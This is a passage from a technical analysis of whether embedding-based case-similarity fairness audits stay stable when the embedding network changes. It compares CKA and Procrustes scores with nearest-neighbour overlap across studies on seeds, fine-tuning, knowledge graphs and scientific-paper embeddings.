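| DGI, 4 | original | 0.52 | 0.013 | 0.01–0.03 | 27% |
| GraphSAGE, 2,048 | original | 0.60 | 0.196 | 0.20–0.33 | 60% |
| GraphSAGE, 2,048 | chosen again | 0.62 | 0.124 | 0.12–0.22 | 62% |
| GraphSAGE, 4,096 | original | 0.90 | 0.185 | 0.19–0.31 | 20% |
| GraphSAGE, 4,096 | chosen again | 0.94 | 0.444 | 0.44–0.61 | 16% |

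With the original settings, increasing GraphSAGE's dimensions from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the aligned cosine from 0.60 to 0.90, but Jaccard similarity fell slightly. With 2,048 dimensions, choosing the settings again raised the aligned cosine a little but cut Jaccard similarity by more than a third.

The high aligned cosine at 4,096 dimensions may come from a direction that all the vectors in a run share, since the formula does not centre the vectors first. Suppose this direction accounts for 90 per cent of every vector's squared length. Rotating one run's shared direction onto the other's would then give an aligned cosine of about 0.90, even if the runs had nothing else in common. Embeddings dominated by a shared direction would also be hard to tell apart, which would fit the drop in accuracy from 60 to 20 per cent.

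High stability can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Those runs had the highest Jaccard similarity of the five, and classifiers trained on different runs gave different answers for only 4 per cent of the test pages, but the classifiers put 95 to 97 per cent of the pages in the most common class. At 2,048 dimensions with the original settings, where accuracy was 60 per cent, classifiers trained on different runs disagreed about 37 per cent of the pages. Classifiers with similar accuracy gave many different answers, as in the comparison of language models by van der Wal and colleagues.

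The study also included artificial networks of 200 to 12,800 nodes. Smaller networks often gave more stable embeddings, and larger ones generally needed more dimensions before node2vec, ASNE and VERSE became stable. A number of dimensions that gives stable neighbours on a small pilot network may therefore be too low for the full network.

None of these networks is a collection of texts, and Schumacher and colleagues tested only one implementation of each method. The results are still useful to an auditor because they isolate the effect of the seed and cover enough methods to show that no single relation between global and local scores holds for all of them.

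### New seeds: knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (France, hasCapital, Paris). An embedding model for such a graph gives each entity a vector and uses the vectors to predict missing facts. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven of these models on three graphs with five seeds each. For each pair of runs, they compared every entity's ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. Cosine distance gave similar results.

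DistMult runs with different seeds on FB15k-237, a graph of 14,541 entities, shared an average of 5.6 of the ten nearest neighbours. That overlap is about 800 times the chance level of 10/14,540, but changing the seed still replaced 44 per cent of the neighbours.

Mean reciprocal rank, the usual measure of such a model's quality, did not reveal this. It is the average, over test questions, of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct answer. For DistMult it was 0.312, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the five runs.

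Méroué and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness one at a time:

- the starting values of the parameters
- the order of the training facts
- the choice of false facts that the model learns to reject
- dropout, which switches off random units during training

Each source of randomness alone changed the neighbours about as much as all four together. When all seeds were fixed and the models were trained on five types of graphics processor, the neighbours changed by a similar amount, presumably because tiny rounding differences grow during training. An auditor who retrains a model from its recorded seeds on different hardware may therefore get different neighbours. The experiment did not test running one finished model on two machines, which should cause far smaller differences.

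The models' predictions were unstable too. On FB15k-237, two runs of RotatE shared an average of 4.3 of their ten highest-ranked answers to a question. When Méroué and colleagues compared all five runs at once, nearly a quarter of the questions had no answer common to all five lists. An average over pairs of runs can therefore overstate how many answers would survive several retrainings. TransE, a simpler model, was much more stable, and two of its runs shared nearly eight answers.

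For each type of model, Méroué and colleagues compared the best, median and worst settings from a search. The worst settings tended to produce the least stable models, but there was no clear difference in stability between the best and the median. Combining predictions from separate runs by voting raised agreement but did not remove the instability, and it required training the model five times.

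The study shows that changing the seed can replace almost half of the neighbours while the quality score stays nearly constant. It does not include a global index, so it can't show whether CKA would have missed these changes.

### Further training of one model

Developers often train an existing language model further. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, measured both global and local similarity after two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example texts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards a model for answers to problems that a program can check.

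The main comparison used two pairs of models, each model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The first pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was fine-tuned from it. The second was that DeepSeek model and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained from it with prolonged reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues then used contrastive learning to turn each of the three models into an embedding model, with the same 1.6 million training examples and settings.

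They compared the models before and after this last step. The paper calls the neighbour score "overlap", but the formula is Jaccard similarity. The values are averages over all layers.

| Pair | Stage | Jaccard, k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | Possible overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | language models | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | embedding models | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 | 0.07–0.13 |
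| Reinforcement learning | language models | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.48–0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | embedding models | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 | 0.47–0.64 |

Chan and colleagues present CKA as heat maps and describe it as high after reinforcement learning and much lower after fine-tuning. The neighbour score also shows that fine-tuning changed the model more. But even after reinforcement learning, the models shared at most about 65 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours.

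Contrastive learning then raised CKA further for the reinforcement-learning pair but lowered Jaccard similarity by 0.010 at k = 10 and by 0.046 at k = 50. Chan and colleagues also followed this pair through saved checkpoints. Most of the global realignment happened in the first 200 of 782 training steps, after which the global scores levelled off. Nearest-neighbour agreement declined over the course of training.

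Chan and colleagues also measured whether the best rotation between the two embedding models mixed their columns or paired them one to one, which would score 1. The score rose from 0.16 to 0.86. By this measure the models had come to use nearly the same coordinate system, but they still disagreed about at least a third of the neighbours.

The difference between the two embedding models did not show up in ordinary benchmark scores. They averaged 46.19 and 46.25 over three training seeds on a multilingual test of text embeddings.

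Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning irreversibly reorganises the local geometry, because contrastive learning does not restore the neighbours. That conclusion needs a seed baseline, because contrastive learning is itself partly random. Two embedding models made from the same language model with different seeds might also have a Jaccard similarity well below 1. If their similarity were also about 0.47, the disagreement between the final embedding models would not be evidence that reinforcement learning has a lasting effect. Comparing the models from the three seeds used for the benchmark averages could settle this.

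This study also compares tokens, whereas an audit would compare documents. Each row is the vector for one token (a word or part of a word) in a worked solution to a hard competition mathematics problem, and the token's nearest neighbours may include the same word elsewhere in the solution. An auditor would normally use one vector per document, often the average of its last-layer token vectors. Averaging could cancel some of the differences between two models, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 for tokens does not predict the value for documents.

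No study in this section reports both CKA and neighbour overlap on whole documents for sentence encoders that differ only in their seed. Ding and colleagues include a seed baseline for BERT, but only for global indices. An auditor would therefore have to measure how much of the disagreement after a model change is ordinary training noise.

### Different models on the same texts

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 text-embedding models on five collections used to test document search. CKA was high for most pairs of models, but the Jaccard similarity between the ten documents that two models retrieved for the same query was mostly below 0.5. A mean Jaccard similarity of 0.5 corresponds to between 5 and 6.7 shared documents out of ten on average, so most pairs shared fewer than seven.

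Each of those means covers only 25 queries. If the scores for single queries had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean would be 0.05. The means therefore indicate the general level of the scores but are too imprecise to establish small differences between pairs of models.

The more recent *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* examines the same question with many more starting points. It uses ten models to embed the titles and abstracts of 500,000 publications from 26 research areas. The models include BERT, several descendants trained on scientific text, and general sentence encoders. Each produces 384 or 768 numbers per text. The study calculates CKA with a correction for small samples, finds each publication's 25 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and averages the scores over all 45 pairs of models.

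| What the study compares | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|
| Average positions of the 26 areas | 0.94 |
| Average positions of 217 narrower specialties | 0.91 |
| Individual papers within an area | 0.63 |

| Pool for the neighbour search | Overlap, k = 25 | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 papers from the same area and period | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| All papers from the same area and period | 0.30 | at most 0.012 |
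| 400,000 papers from all areas and periods | 0.18 | 0.00006 |

The CKA of 0.94 measures how similarly the models arrange whole research areas, each represented by the average of 256 papers. CKA was much lower for individual papers. When the study averaged papers in 26 random groups instead, CKA was still 0.63, so some of the agreement between area averages would appear even if the groups weren't real research areas. An auditor who reads a high CKA therefore needs to know what each row of the data represented. CKA computed on category averages is an even weaker guide to nearest-neighbour agreement than CKA computed on individual items.

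Two models shared about eight of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours when the search covered only papers from its area and period, and four or five when it covered the general collection. The general collection had many more papers, but it also included other disciplines and periods, so its size alone may not explain the drop.

Duplicate records explain very little of the disagreement. In the study, removing duplicates and records with signs of errors raised overlap within areas and periods from 30.6 to 31.4 per cent. With the number of candidates held equal, the gain was less than 0.3 percentage points. The filter would not remove different papers with nearly the same findings, so some of the remaining disagreement may still come from harmless swaps between such papers.

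The models' agreement also extends beyond broad topics, unlike in the example with ten topics. The study compared the overlap in two searches, one among 256 papers from a single specialty and one among 256 papers from the surrounding area. The overlap was only 1.35 percentage points lower on average in the narrower search, and it was higher in 90 of the 217 specialties. If the models had agreed only about which specialty each paper belonged to, the overlap in the narrower search would have been about 0.10, the level expected by chance.

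In the study, pairs of models with higher CKA usually shared more nearest neighbours, although the average overlap was only about 0.3. The rank correlation between CKA and overlap across the 45 pairs was 0.92, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. Procrustes similarity ranked the pairs much as CKA did, with an average correlation of 0.89 within groups of papers from the same area and period.

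### Changing the text instead of the model

The same study tested how much the neighbours change when the same model reads less text. This test used 52,000 papers, with a pool of 2,000 for each area. The baseline was always the title and abstract together.

| Change | Corrected CKA | Overlap, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, same text | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Same model, title only | 0.63 | 0.29 |
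| Same model, abstract only | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Leaving out the title gave a CKA of 0.97 and an overlap of 0.78, whereas the earlier invented example had the same CKA but an overlap of 0.10. The real papers kept most of their neighbours because the two versions still arranged the papers within each area similarly. Even so, an audit that looked up 25 similar papers would lose five or six of them, although CKA was only 0.03 below its maximum.

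Giving a model only the title changed its nearest neighbours about as much, on average, as switching to another model, but the effect varied between models. MPNet, a general sentence encoder, kept 48 per cent of its neighbours, while SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, kept 16 per cent.

How software turns a model's output into one vector also matters. Four of the ten models, including BERT and SciBERT, were not designed to compare whole documents, so the study averaged their token vectors. When it instead used the vector from a single special position, title-only input replaced fewer neighbours than switching models did, the reverse of the result with averaging. Changing the text or this setting therefore in effect changes the embedding network, even if an auditor keeps the same model.

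Input limits can change which neighbours a model finds without anyone noticing. With its standard settings, the sentence encoder MiniLM accepts at most 256 tokens, which truncated almost half the papers. MPNet's limit truncated a fifth of them. If two models process different amounts of the same text, they may find different neighbours partly because one of them never received the end of it.

### Crowded and sparse areas

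An auditor could avoid choosing k by counting every case within a fixed distance as similar, but the audit would then depend on how crowded each part of the map is, which also differs among the ten models. For each of the 325 pairs of research areas, the study determined which area's papers were more spread out, as measured by the angles between their vectors. It counted a result only if the same area was more spread out in all 26 selections of papers.

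In 81 per cent of the pairs, at least two models consistently gave opposite answers. Most of the differences were small, and counting only those of more than 10 per cent reduced the share to 6 per cent. A fixed distance could still include noticeably more physics papers than medical ones under one model and noticeably fewer under another, because a small change in distance can add many papers where they are densely packed.

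Like the overlap figures, these results measure only how much the models agree. When two models give a paper different neighbours, the study has no independent judgement of which list is better. Its models are also smaller and older than many current embedding services, and all the texts are labelled as English, so an auditor can't assume that the 30 per cent overlap would hold for two current models.

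### The scores side by side

The table gives global and neighbour scores for the same change wherever a study reports both. Brackets show the range of mean overlap possible for a given mean Jaccard similarity.

| Study | Change | Global score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlandt and colleagues | New seed, word2vec, one word | None given | Overlap 0.40, k = 10 |
| Schumacher and colleagues | New seed, node2vec | Often near 1 at larger sizes | Jaccard hardly ever near 1 |
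| Schumacher and colleagues | New seed, GraphSAGE, 2,048 dimensions | Aligned cosine 0.60 | Jaccard 0.20 (0.20–0.33) |
| Schumacher and colleagues | New seed, GraphSAGE, 4,096 dimensions | Aligned cosine 0.90 | Jaccard 0.19 (0.19–0.31) |
| Méroué and colleagues | New seed, DistMult | None given | Overlap 0.56, k = 10 |
| Chan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | CKA high | Jaccard 0.48 (0.48–0.65), k = 10 |
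| Chan and colleagues | The same, then contrastive learning | CKA higher still | Jaccard 0.47 (0.47–0.64), k = 10 |
| Chan and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | CKA much lower | Jaccard 0.07 (0.07–0.13), k = 10 |
| Caspari and colleagues | Another text-embedding model | CKA high for most pairs | Jaccard mostly below 0.5 (below 0.67), k = 10 |
| *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* | Another text-embedding model | CKA 0.63 | Overlap 0.31, k = 25 |
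| *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* | Same model, title left out | CKA 0.97 | Overlap 0.78, k = 25 |

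## Which kind of similarity a case-similarity audit depends on

Replacing the embedding network can change most of a case's neighbours. An audit that lists similar disputes would then produce a different list, but one that scores how consistently the model treats similar disputes may produce the same score, because the new neighbours may have the same verdicts as the old ones.

| What the audit reports | What must stay the same | What can change without affecting the result |
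|---|---|---|
| A list of similar cases, by name | Which cases are neighbours | How far away they are |
| A consistency score, which compares a case's verdict with its neighbours' average | The neighbours' average verdict | Which cases the neighbours are |
| All cases within a fixed distance | Which distances fall below the threshold | Distances well above or below it |
| A statement about broad groups | Which group each case belongs to | The arrangement within each group |

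### Lists of similar cases

An auditor might give a tenant's lawyer the ten disputes most similar to the tenant's, with the model's verdict on each. If a list made with another network would share only three of those disputes, the selection depends mostly on which network the auditor chose. Neighbour overlap directly measures how many disputes the two lists share.

The choice of neighbours can also affect a model's answers. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) uses text embeddings to pair similar medical questions, then gives a language model both questions in each pair together so that it can treat them consistently. A different embedding network might pair the questions differently, which would change the prompts and could change the answers.

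### Fixed distances

Some definitions of fairness use the distances themselves. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the preprint of the 2012 proposal mentioned in the first section, uses the distance between two people to limit how much their probabilities of an outcome can differ. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 0.1. A network that puts them 0.2 apart doubles the permitted gap, even if every applicant keeps the same neighbours.

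*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* turns this condition into a score. For every pair of people, it divides the difference between their predictions by the Euclidean distance between the two people. The score is the 99th percentile of these ratios, and a model counts as fair if the score is at most 1. If an auditor used this score with embeddings and switched to a network that halved every distance, a score of 0.8 would become 1.6. The same model would go from fair to unfair, even though CKA, Procrustes similarity and neighbour overlap between the two networks would all be 1.

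A fixed threshold for "similar enough" has the same problem. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a chosen distance. The average includes the person's own prediction, so someone with no neighbours in range gets a gap of zero, the best possible score. The paper therefore reports separately how many people have at least one neighbour other than themselves. If an auditor kept the same threshold but switched to a network that spread the cases farther apart, more cases would have no neighbours and the model could look fairer. Choosing a new threshold for each network would correct for overall scale, but not for the differences in crowding described in the previous section.

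### Statements about groups

Some audits report findings about groups, for example that the model sides with tenants more often than with shoppers. If the groups come from existing labels, such as the type of dispute, changing the embedding network does not affect the findings. If the auditor finds the groups by clustering the embeddings, the findings hold as long as both networks sort the cases into the same groups, however they arrange the cases within each group. In the ten-topic example, two networks shared only a tenth of their neighbours, but every statement about a whole topic would still hold after changing networks.

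Small differences in sorting have small effects. If the housing cluster contains 100 disputes in each network and 95 of them are the same, the share in which the model sides with the tenant can change by at most 5 percentage points.

### Where the consistency score comes from

Dwork and colleagues assumed that someone would supply a suitable distance between people, and they called justifying this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, objected that the assumption partly reduces the problem of fair classification to the problem of finding a fair distance. (Three of them had also worked on the earlier paper.)

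Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency score to compare classifiers on data about credit, income and hospital stays. They found each person's neighbours using the original attributes rather than a learned embedding, so retraining a classifier could not change anyone's neighbours.

The formula printed in their paper divides by k in the wrong place. With ten neighbours, it gives a classifier that predicts 1 for everyone a score of 0.1, although perfect consistency should give 1. An older version of the documentation for AIF360, a software library of fairness measures, repeats the printed formula. The current documentation averages the neighbours' predictions first, which gives this classifier a score of 1, and uses five neighbours by default.

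A related method from discrimination law is situation testing, in which investigators compare people who are alike except for a protected attribute, such as gender. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted the idea to search records of past decisions. If a woman claims that a bank refused her a loan because of her gender, their procedure tests the claim in four steps.

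1. Find the k women whose applications were most like hers.
2. Find the k men whose applications were most like hers.
3. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's.
4. Check whether the difference is statistically significant.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) give a confidence interval for the fourth step. Suppose the bank rejected 8 of the 10 women and 4 of the 10 men. The difference is 0.40, and the lower end of the one-sided 95 per cent interval is about 0.07, so the claim is significant. If a different distance measure replaced one rejected woman with one the bank accepted, the difference would fall to 0.30 and the lower end to about −0.05. The claim would no longer be significant, although the bank's decisions were the same. The interval accounts for chance in each group's outcomes but not for changes in the group's membership.

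These methods originally computed distance with fixed formulas on attributes such as salary, but more recent ones can learn it. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight to give each attribute, and Zhao and Ng's score can use a learned embedding. If the distance is learned, retraining can change a person's neighbours and therefore their score. Zhao and Ng point out that a change in the reference population can also change the score.

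### How far overlap limits the score

Let 1 stand for the verdict "justified" and 0 for "not justified". Two neighbour sets of size k with overlap O have kO cases in common, which contribute equally to both averages. Different cases fill the other k(1 − O) places. At the extreme, all of A's have the verdict 1 and all of B's have the verdict 0. Therefore

change in the neighbours' average ≤ 1 − O.

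The case's own verdict does not change, so the gap between that verdict and the average can also change by at most 1 − O. For a whole pool, the consistency score can change by at most 1 minus the mean overlap.

This bound holds for any audited model whose verdicts lie between 0 and 1. An auditor who already has the verdicts and both neighbour sets can recalculate the score instead, but the bound can be calculated before anyone runs the audited model. The bound is weak when overlap is low. With an overlap of 0.3, roughly what ten models averaged on scientific articles, the score could change by up to 0.7.

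Most changes are much smaller. Suppose the neighbours that only one network finds are independent draws from a local pool of cases, of which a share p have the verdict 1. Each draw has a variance of p(1 − p). The difference between the two averages depends on 2k(1 − O) draws, each divided by k, so its standard deviation is

√(2(1 − O)p(1 − p)/k).

For O = 0.3, p = 0.7 and k = 10, the typical change is 0.17. It shrinks with more neighbours, to 0.11 for k = 25, and grows with fewer, to 0.24 for k = 5, the AIF360 default. It also depends on how mixed the verdicts are.

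| Share of the local pool with the verdict 1 | Typical change, O = 0.3 and k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

### A flag that depends on the network

Suppose the model judges that the tenant with the broken heating is justified, and the auditor flags any case whose verdict matches those of fewer than seven of its ten nearest neighbours. Networks A and B have three of the tenant case's ten neighbours in common.

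| Neighbours | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by A and B | 3 | 0 |
| Only in A | 5 | 2 |
| Only in B | 2 | 5 |

Under A, eight of the ten neighbours have the tenant's verdict, so the gap is 0.2 and the auditor does not flag the case. Under B, only five do, so the gap is 0.5 and the auditor flags it.

The change of 0.3 is less than half of what the bound allows. With independent draws and p = 0.7, about one case in seven would change by at least this much.

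Suppose the model gives the verdict "justified" to every dispute in the area where both networks find their neighbours. Both averages are then 1, even if the networks have no neighbours in common. If the model rules against the heating tenant but for everyone in the surrounding disputes, the gap is 1 under both networks, so the exception is equally easy to find with either. Low overlap is therefore mainly a problem for borderline findings where verdicts are mixed.

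Uniform verdicts can still be wrong. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a system that recommends rejecting every college applicant. The system treats similar people alike because it treats everyone alike, so its consistency score would be 1 with any embedding network. But applicants who could have succeeded have good reason to complain.

### Do the changes cancel in an average?

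When the published result is one average over all cases, changes in single cases sometimes cancel out. If 1,000 cases each change by a typical 0.17 in random, independent directions, the average changes by only about 0.005. With 20 cases it changes by about 0.04, so an average for a small subgroup is less reliable.

The changes do not cancel if they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose neighbours found only by A match the case's verdict 80 per cent of the time, and those found only by B match it 60 per cent of the time. The expected drop in agreement is the proportion of neighbours replaced multiplied by the difference between these rates. With an overlap of 0.3, that is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, however many cases the audit covers. Such a drop could occur if A groups disputes mainly by the relationship between the parties, B groups them mainly by the disputed object, and the model's verdicts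 depend on the relationship.

A single hub can also change many cases' scores at once. In an earlier example with k = 4, one hub belonged to 200 of 1,000 neighbour sets in the first network and to none of those 200 in network B. If the hub's verdict differed from those of all 200 cases and its replacements' verdicts matched them, each case's agreement would rise by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.05.

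The list of flagged cases may change even when the average is stable. Suppose the flagging rule is the same, the overlap is 0.3, and 70 per cent of the cases in each local pool share the verdict of the case under audit. With independent draws, the auditor flags about 35 per cent of cases under each network, but only about 17 per cent under both. Switching from A to B would therefore remove about half of the flags and add about as many new ones.

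Many people who use audits need the individual results. Someone who wants to appeal, for example, is not helped by the errors cancelling across the pool. Zhao and Ng designed their score to identify people whom a model treats differently from similar people, and Alvarez and Ruggieri test one person's claim at a time. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, measure how harm is spread across subgroups, but keep the evidence for each individual so that it can support an appeal or a legal case.

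### Stability and validity

An audit is stable if its result stays the same when the network changes. Its neighbours are valid if a competent judge would call them similar cases for the purpose of the audit. Two networks can agree completely on neighbours that are not valid. Suppose many of the disputes came in through the same online form, and both networks put descriptions with the form's stock phrases close together. The tenant's ten neighbours could then be the same in both networks but concern anything from refunds to parking. The overlap would be 1, but comparing the verdicts would not show whether the model treats similar disputes alike.

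A similar problem arises when an audit finds neighbours using the audited model's own last layer. The model calculates its verdict from that layer's vectors, so cases that lie close together there tend to get the same verdict. If the vectors don't reflect how long the heating was broken, a one-day fault may sit next to a one-month fault and get the same verdict, which the audit would count as consistent treatment. In their experiments, Zhao and Ng deliberately used the same representation for the model and the neighbours, so that both were based on the same similarities. That is reasonable for training a model to be consistent, but an independent audit needs a measure of similarity that does not come from the model.

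Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect who is truly similar for a given task or, failing that, the best approximation society could agree on. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A commercial embedding model fits this role poorly because the public usually cannot examine how it was trained or propose changes to it.

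Even experts may disagree about who is similar. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of three job applicants. It is hard to say which two are closest if the employer has not decided how to compare their qualifications. Alvarez and Ruggieri discuss a harder example, in which a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have similar figures. They argue that this ignores the effect of gender on pay, and use a causal model to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare her with men close to those figures. Either comparison could be stable, so measuring stability cannot show which is right.

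An auditor needs human judgements to check validity. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score the similarity of a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee fair treatment of every pair, but an auditor could estimate this way how many of a network's neighbours the experts would accept.

Low overlap can itself be evidence of a validity problem. Suppose experts could name the ten cases in the pool that are most similar to the tenant's, and that network A finds a share a of them and network B a share b. If a and b add up to more than 1, the two networks must have found some of the same cases, and they share only a fraction O of their neighbours. So

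a + b ≤ 1 + O.

With an overlap of 0.3, the two networks find an average of at most 65 per cent of the right cases, so at least one misses 35 per cent or more. This limit applies only if there are exactly ten right answers. Two lists of ten that share three cases contain 17 different cases, and if the experts would accept all 17 as similar, both lists are valid.

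## When a global index is enough, and what to report when it is not

A global index can be a better guide than a count of shared neighbours when a question about two networks concerns all the cases together. Researchers have tested which similarity measures best predict how networks behave, and CKA and Procrustes similarity often do well.

### How well each measure predicts behaviour

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald et al., 2024) tests 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so each of its six tests uses other evidence of which networks should be more alike.

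- Two tests use networks that differ only in their training seed. They check whether pairs with more similar representations also have closer accuracy, or give more similar outputs.
- Three tests use groups of networks trained in different ways: with scrambled labels, with a clue to the answer added to the inputs, or with distorted inputs. Two networks from the same group should score as more alike than two from different groups.
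- One test uses the layers of a single network, where nearby layers should score as more alike than distant ones.

No measure did best across text, images and graphs. Linear CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and 11th on graphs. The Jaccard similarity of neighbour sets did best on images, and neighbour measures as a group did well on graphs. Procrustes similarity consistently ranked in the top half.

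The output test is the most relevant to an auditor because it compares answers to individual cases. The table shows the average of the published rank correlations between how similar two networks' representations are and how often the networks gave the same answer.

| Data | Combinations of network and dataset | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, using the vector that the classifier reads | 6 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
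| Text, using the average of all token vectors | 4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Images | 14 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Graphs | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

On text, CKA predicted agreement much better than the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours did. Both measures were unreliable, however. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CKA's correlation with agreement ranged from −0.31 to 0.80 depending on the architecture. The number of possible answers may also matter. The text tasks had two or three, so a case could change most of its neighbours and still get the same answer. The neighbour measure did better on the image tasks, which had 100.

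*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) later repeated part of the benchmark with some newer measures and found a similar ranking. CKA was again clearly best on text, while measures restricted to neighbours did best on images. Its text test covered only one dataset and two older models, BERT and ALBERT. The original benchmark also included one newer language model, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, so neither study shows how the measures perform on current commercial embedding models.

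Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found stronger support for global indices. They compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and recorded which images it misclassified and how. They correlated the similarity of the models' representations with the similarity of their behaviour. Procrustes similarity had the highest average correlation (0.70), followed by CKA (0.66). Neighbour overlap was not among the three measures that stood out.

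Those correlations partly reflect large differences between the models. The 19 models included untrained networks, which behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure could score well just by detecting whether a network had been trained. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore smaller differences, such as those caused by a new random initialization. An auditor who replaces one working embedding model with another needs a measure that detects those smaller differences.

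### Why CKA suits linear classifiers

Harvey and Lipshutz's result about linear readouts helps explain why CKA can predict behaviour. A linear readout scores each case by a weighted sum of its coordinates, as a linear classifier does. A simple version of the result takes one line to derive.

Suppose we give every case a random target number, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write the targets as a list z. Let K_A and K_B be the networks' centred tables of dot products. A simple readout scores each case by adding up all the targets, each multiplied by the dot product between its case and the case being scored. The scores are then K_A z for network A and K_B z for network B. If we multiply the two networks' scores case by case, add up the products and average over all random targets, we get

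average of (K_A z)·(K_B z) = Σᵢⱼ K_A,ij K_B,ij.

The right-hand side is the numerator of CKA. It includes every pair of cases, whether or not the two are neighbours, because a linear readout uses the whole map.

A global index is therefore reasonable if the auditor plans to train a linear classifier on the embeddings, for example to sort disputes by topic. The auditor should still test the classifier on that task. A global index also suits findings about broad groups.

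CKA can also help shortlist replacement models. In the comparison of ten models on scientific papers, pairs with higher CKA usually shared more neighbours. To compute CKA, the auditor needs to embed only a sample of the pool with each candidate, whereas a neighbour search needs the full pool. If the auditor has already embedded the full pool with both networks, however, finding the neighbours takes little more work than computing CKA.

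Global and local scores can also rise and fall together within a network. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, compared image and text vectors at each layer of six models that process both images and text, using CKA and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours. The two scores generally followed the same trend across layers. This supports using CKA to find the layers where the relation between images and text changes, but not to estimate neighbour overlap.

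### When a global index misleads

Five conditions make a high global score a poor guide to an audit's stability. An auditor can check for each of them.

| Condition | What the score can hide | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The cases form strong clusters | Different arrangements within clusters | Compute the index within each cluster |
| A few directions hold most of the variance | Disagreement in the other directions | Remove those directions and compute it again |
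| Neighbour margins are small | Swaps caused by tiny changes in distance | Compare the margins with typical changes in distance |
| There are few cases relative to dimensions | Agreement by chance | Shuffle the rows |
| One subgroup moves while the rest stays | The neighbours that the subgroup loses | Compute the overlap for each subgroup |

Checks within clusters use fewer cases, so chance can inflate their similarity scores. In the ten-topic example, the two networks have nothing in common within a topic, but CKA within a topic would still be about 0.5 by chance because each topic has only 100 cases spread over 100 internal directions. The auditor would have to calibrate the score by shuffling.

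Even a moderate reduction in the number of cases can raise CKA. Zhu and Wu compared image and text vectors with 4,096 dimensions in Cambrian, one of the six models they studied. At layer 15, average CKA rose from 0.341 with samples of 5,000 image–text pairs to 0.384 with samples of 500.

A change confined to one subgroup is especially easy to miss. Suppose network B is identical to A for nine of the ten topics but arranges the housing disputes in an unrelated way. CKA is then about 0.995 and the mean overlap at k = 10 is 0.91, although a housing dispute keeps only about one of its ten neighbours. Both averages are therefore nearly useless for an audit of how the model treats tenants.

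### Measures between global and local

Several measures combine features of CKA and neighbour overlap. The table shows the approximate score each would give the original ten-topic networks, which agree only about topics.

| Measure | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.97 |
| CKA with a narrow kernel | Above 0.9 at any width |
| PNKA, for a typical case | 0.97 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.10 |
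| Manifold-approximated alignment, k = 10 | At most 0.10 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.10 |

CKA with a narrow kernel replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls quickly as distance grows, so close pairs count more. This helps when two maps have the same local structure but different overall shapes. Islam and colleagues compared points on a rolled-up sheet with matching points on an S-shaped one. CKA gave a low score with a kernel as wide as the median distance, but showed that the sheets matched when the kernel was narrow.

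The kernel width is hard to choose. If it is too small, each case has almost no similarity to any other, so both networks' tables have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and CKA is 1 even for unrelated networks. This is why no width reveals the disagreement in the ten-topic example. Leaving out the diagonal avoids this false agreement, but with a very narrow kernel the score then depends mainly on the few closest pairs in the pool, which may be near-duplicates.

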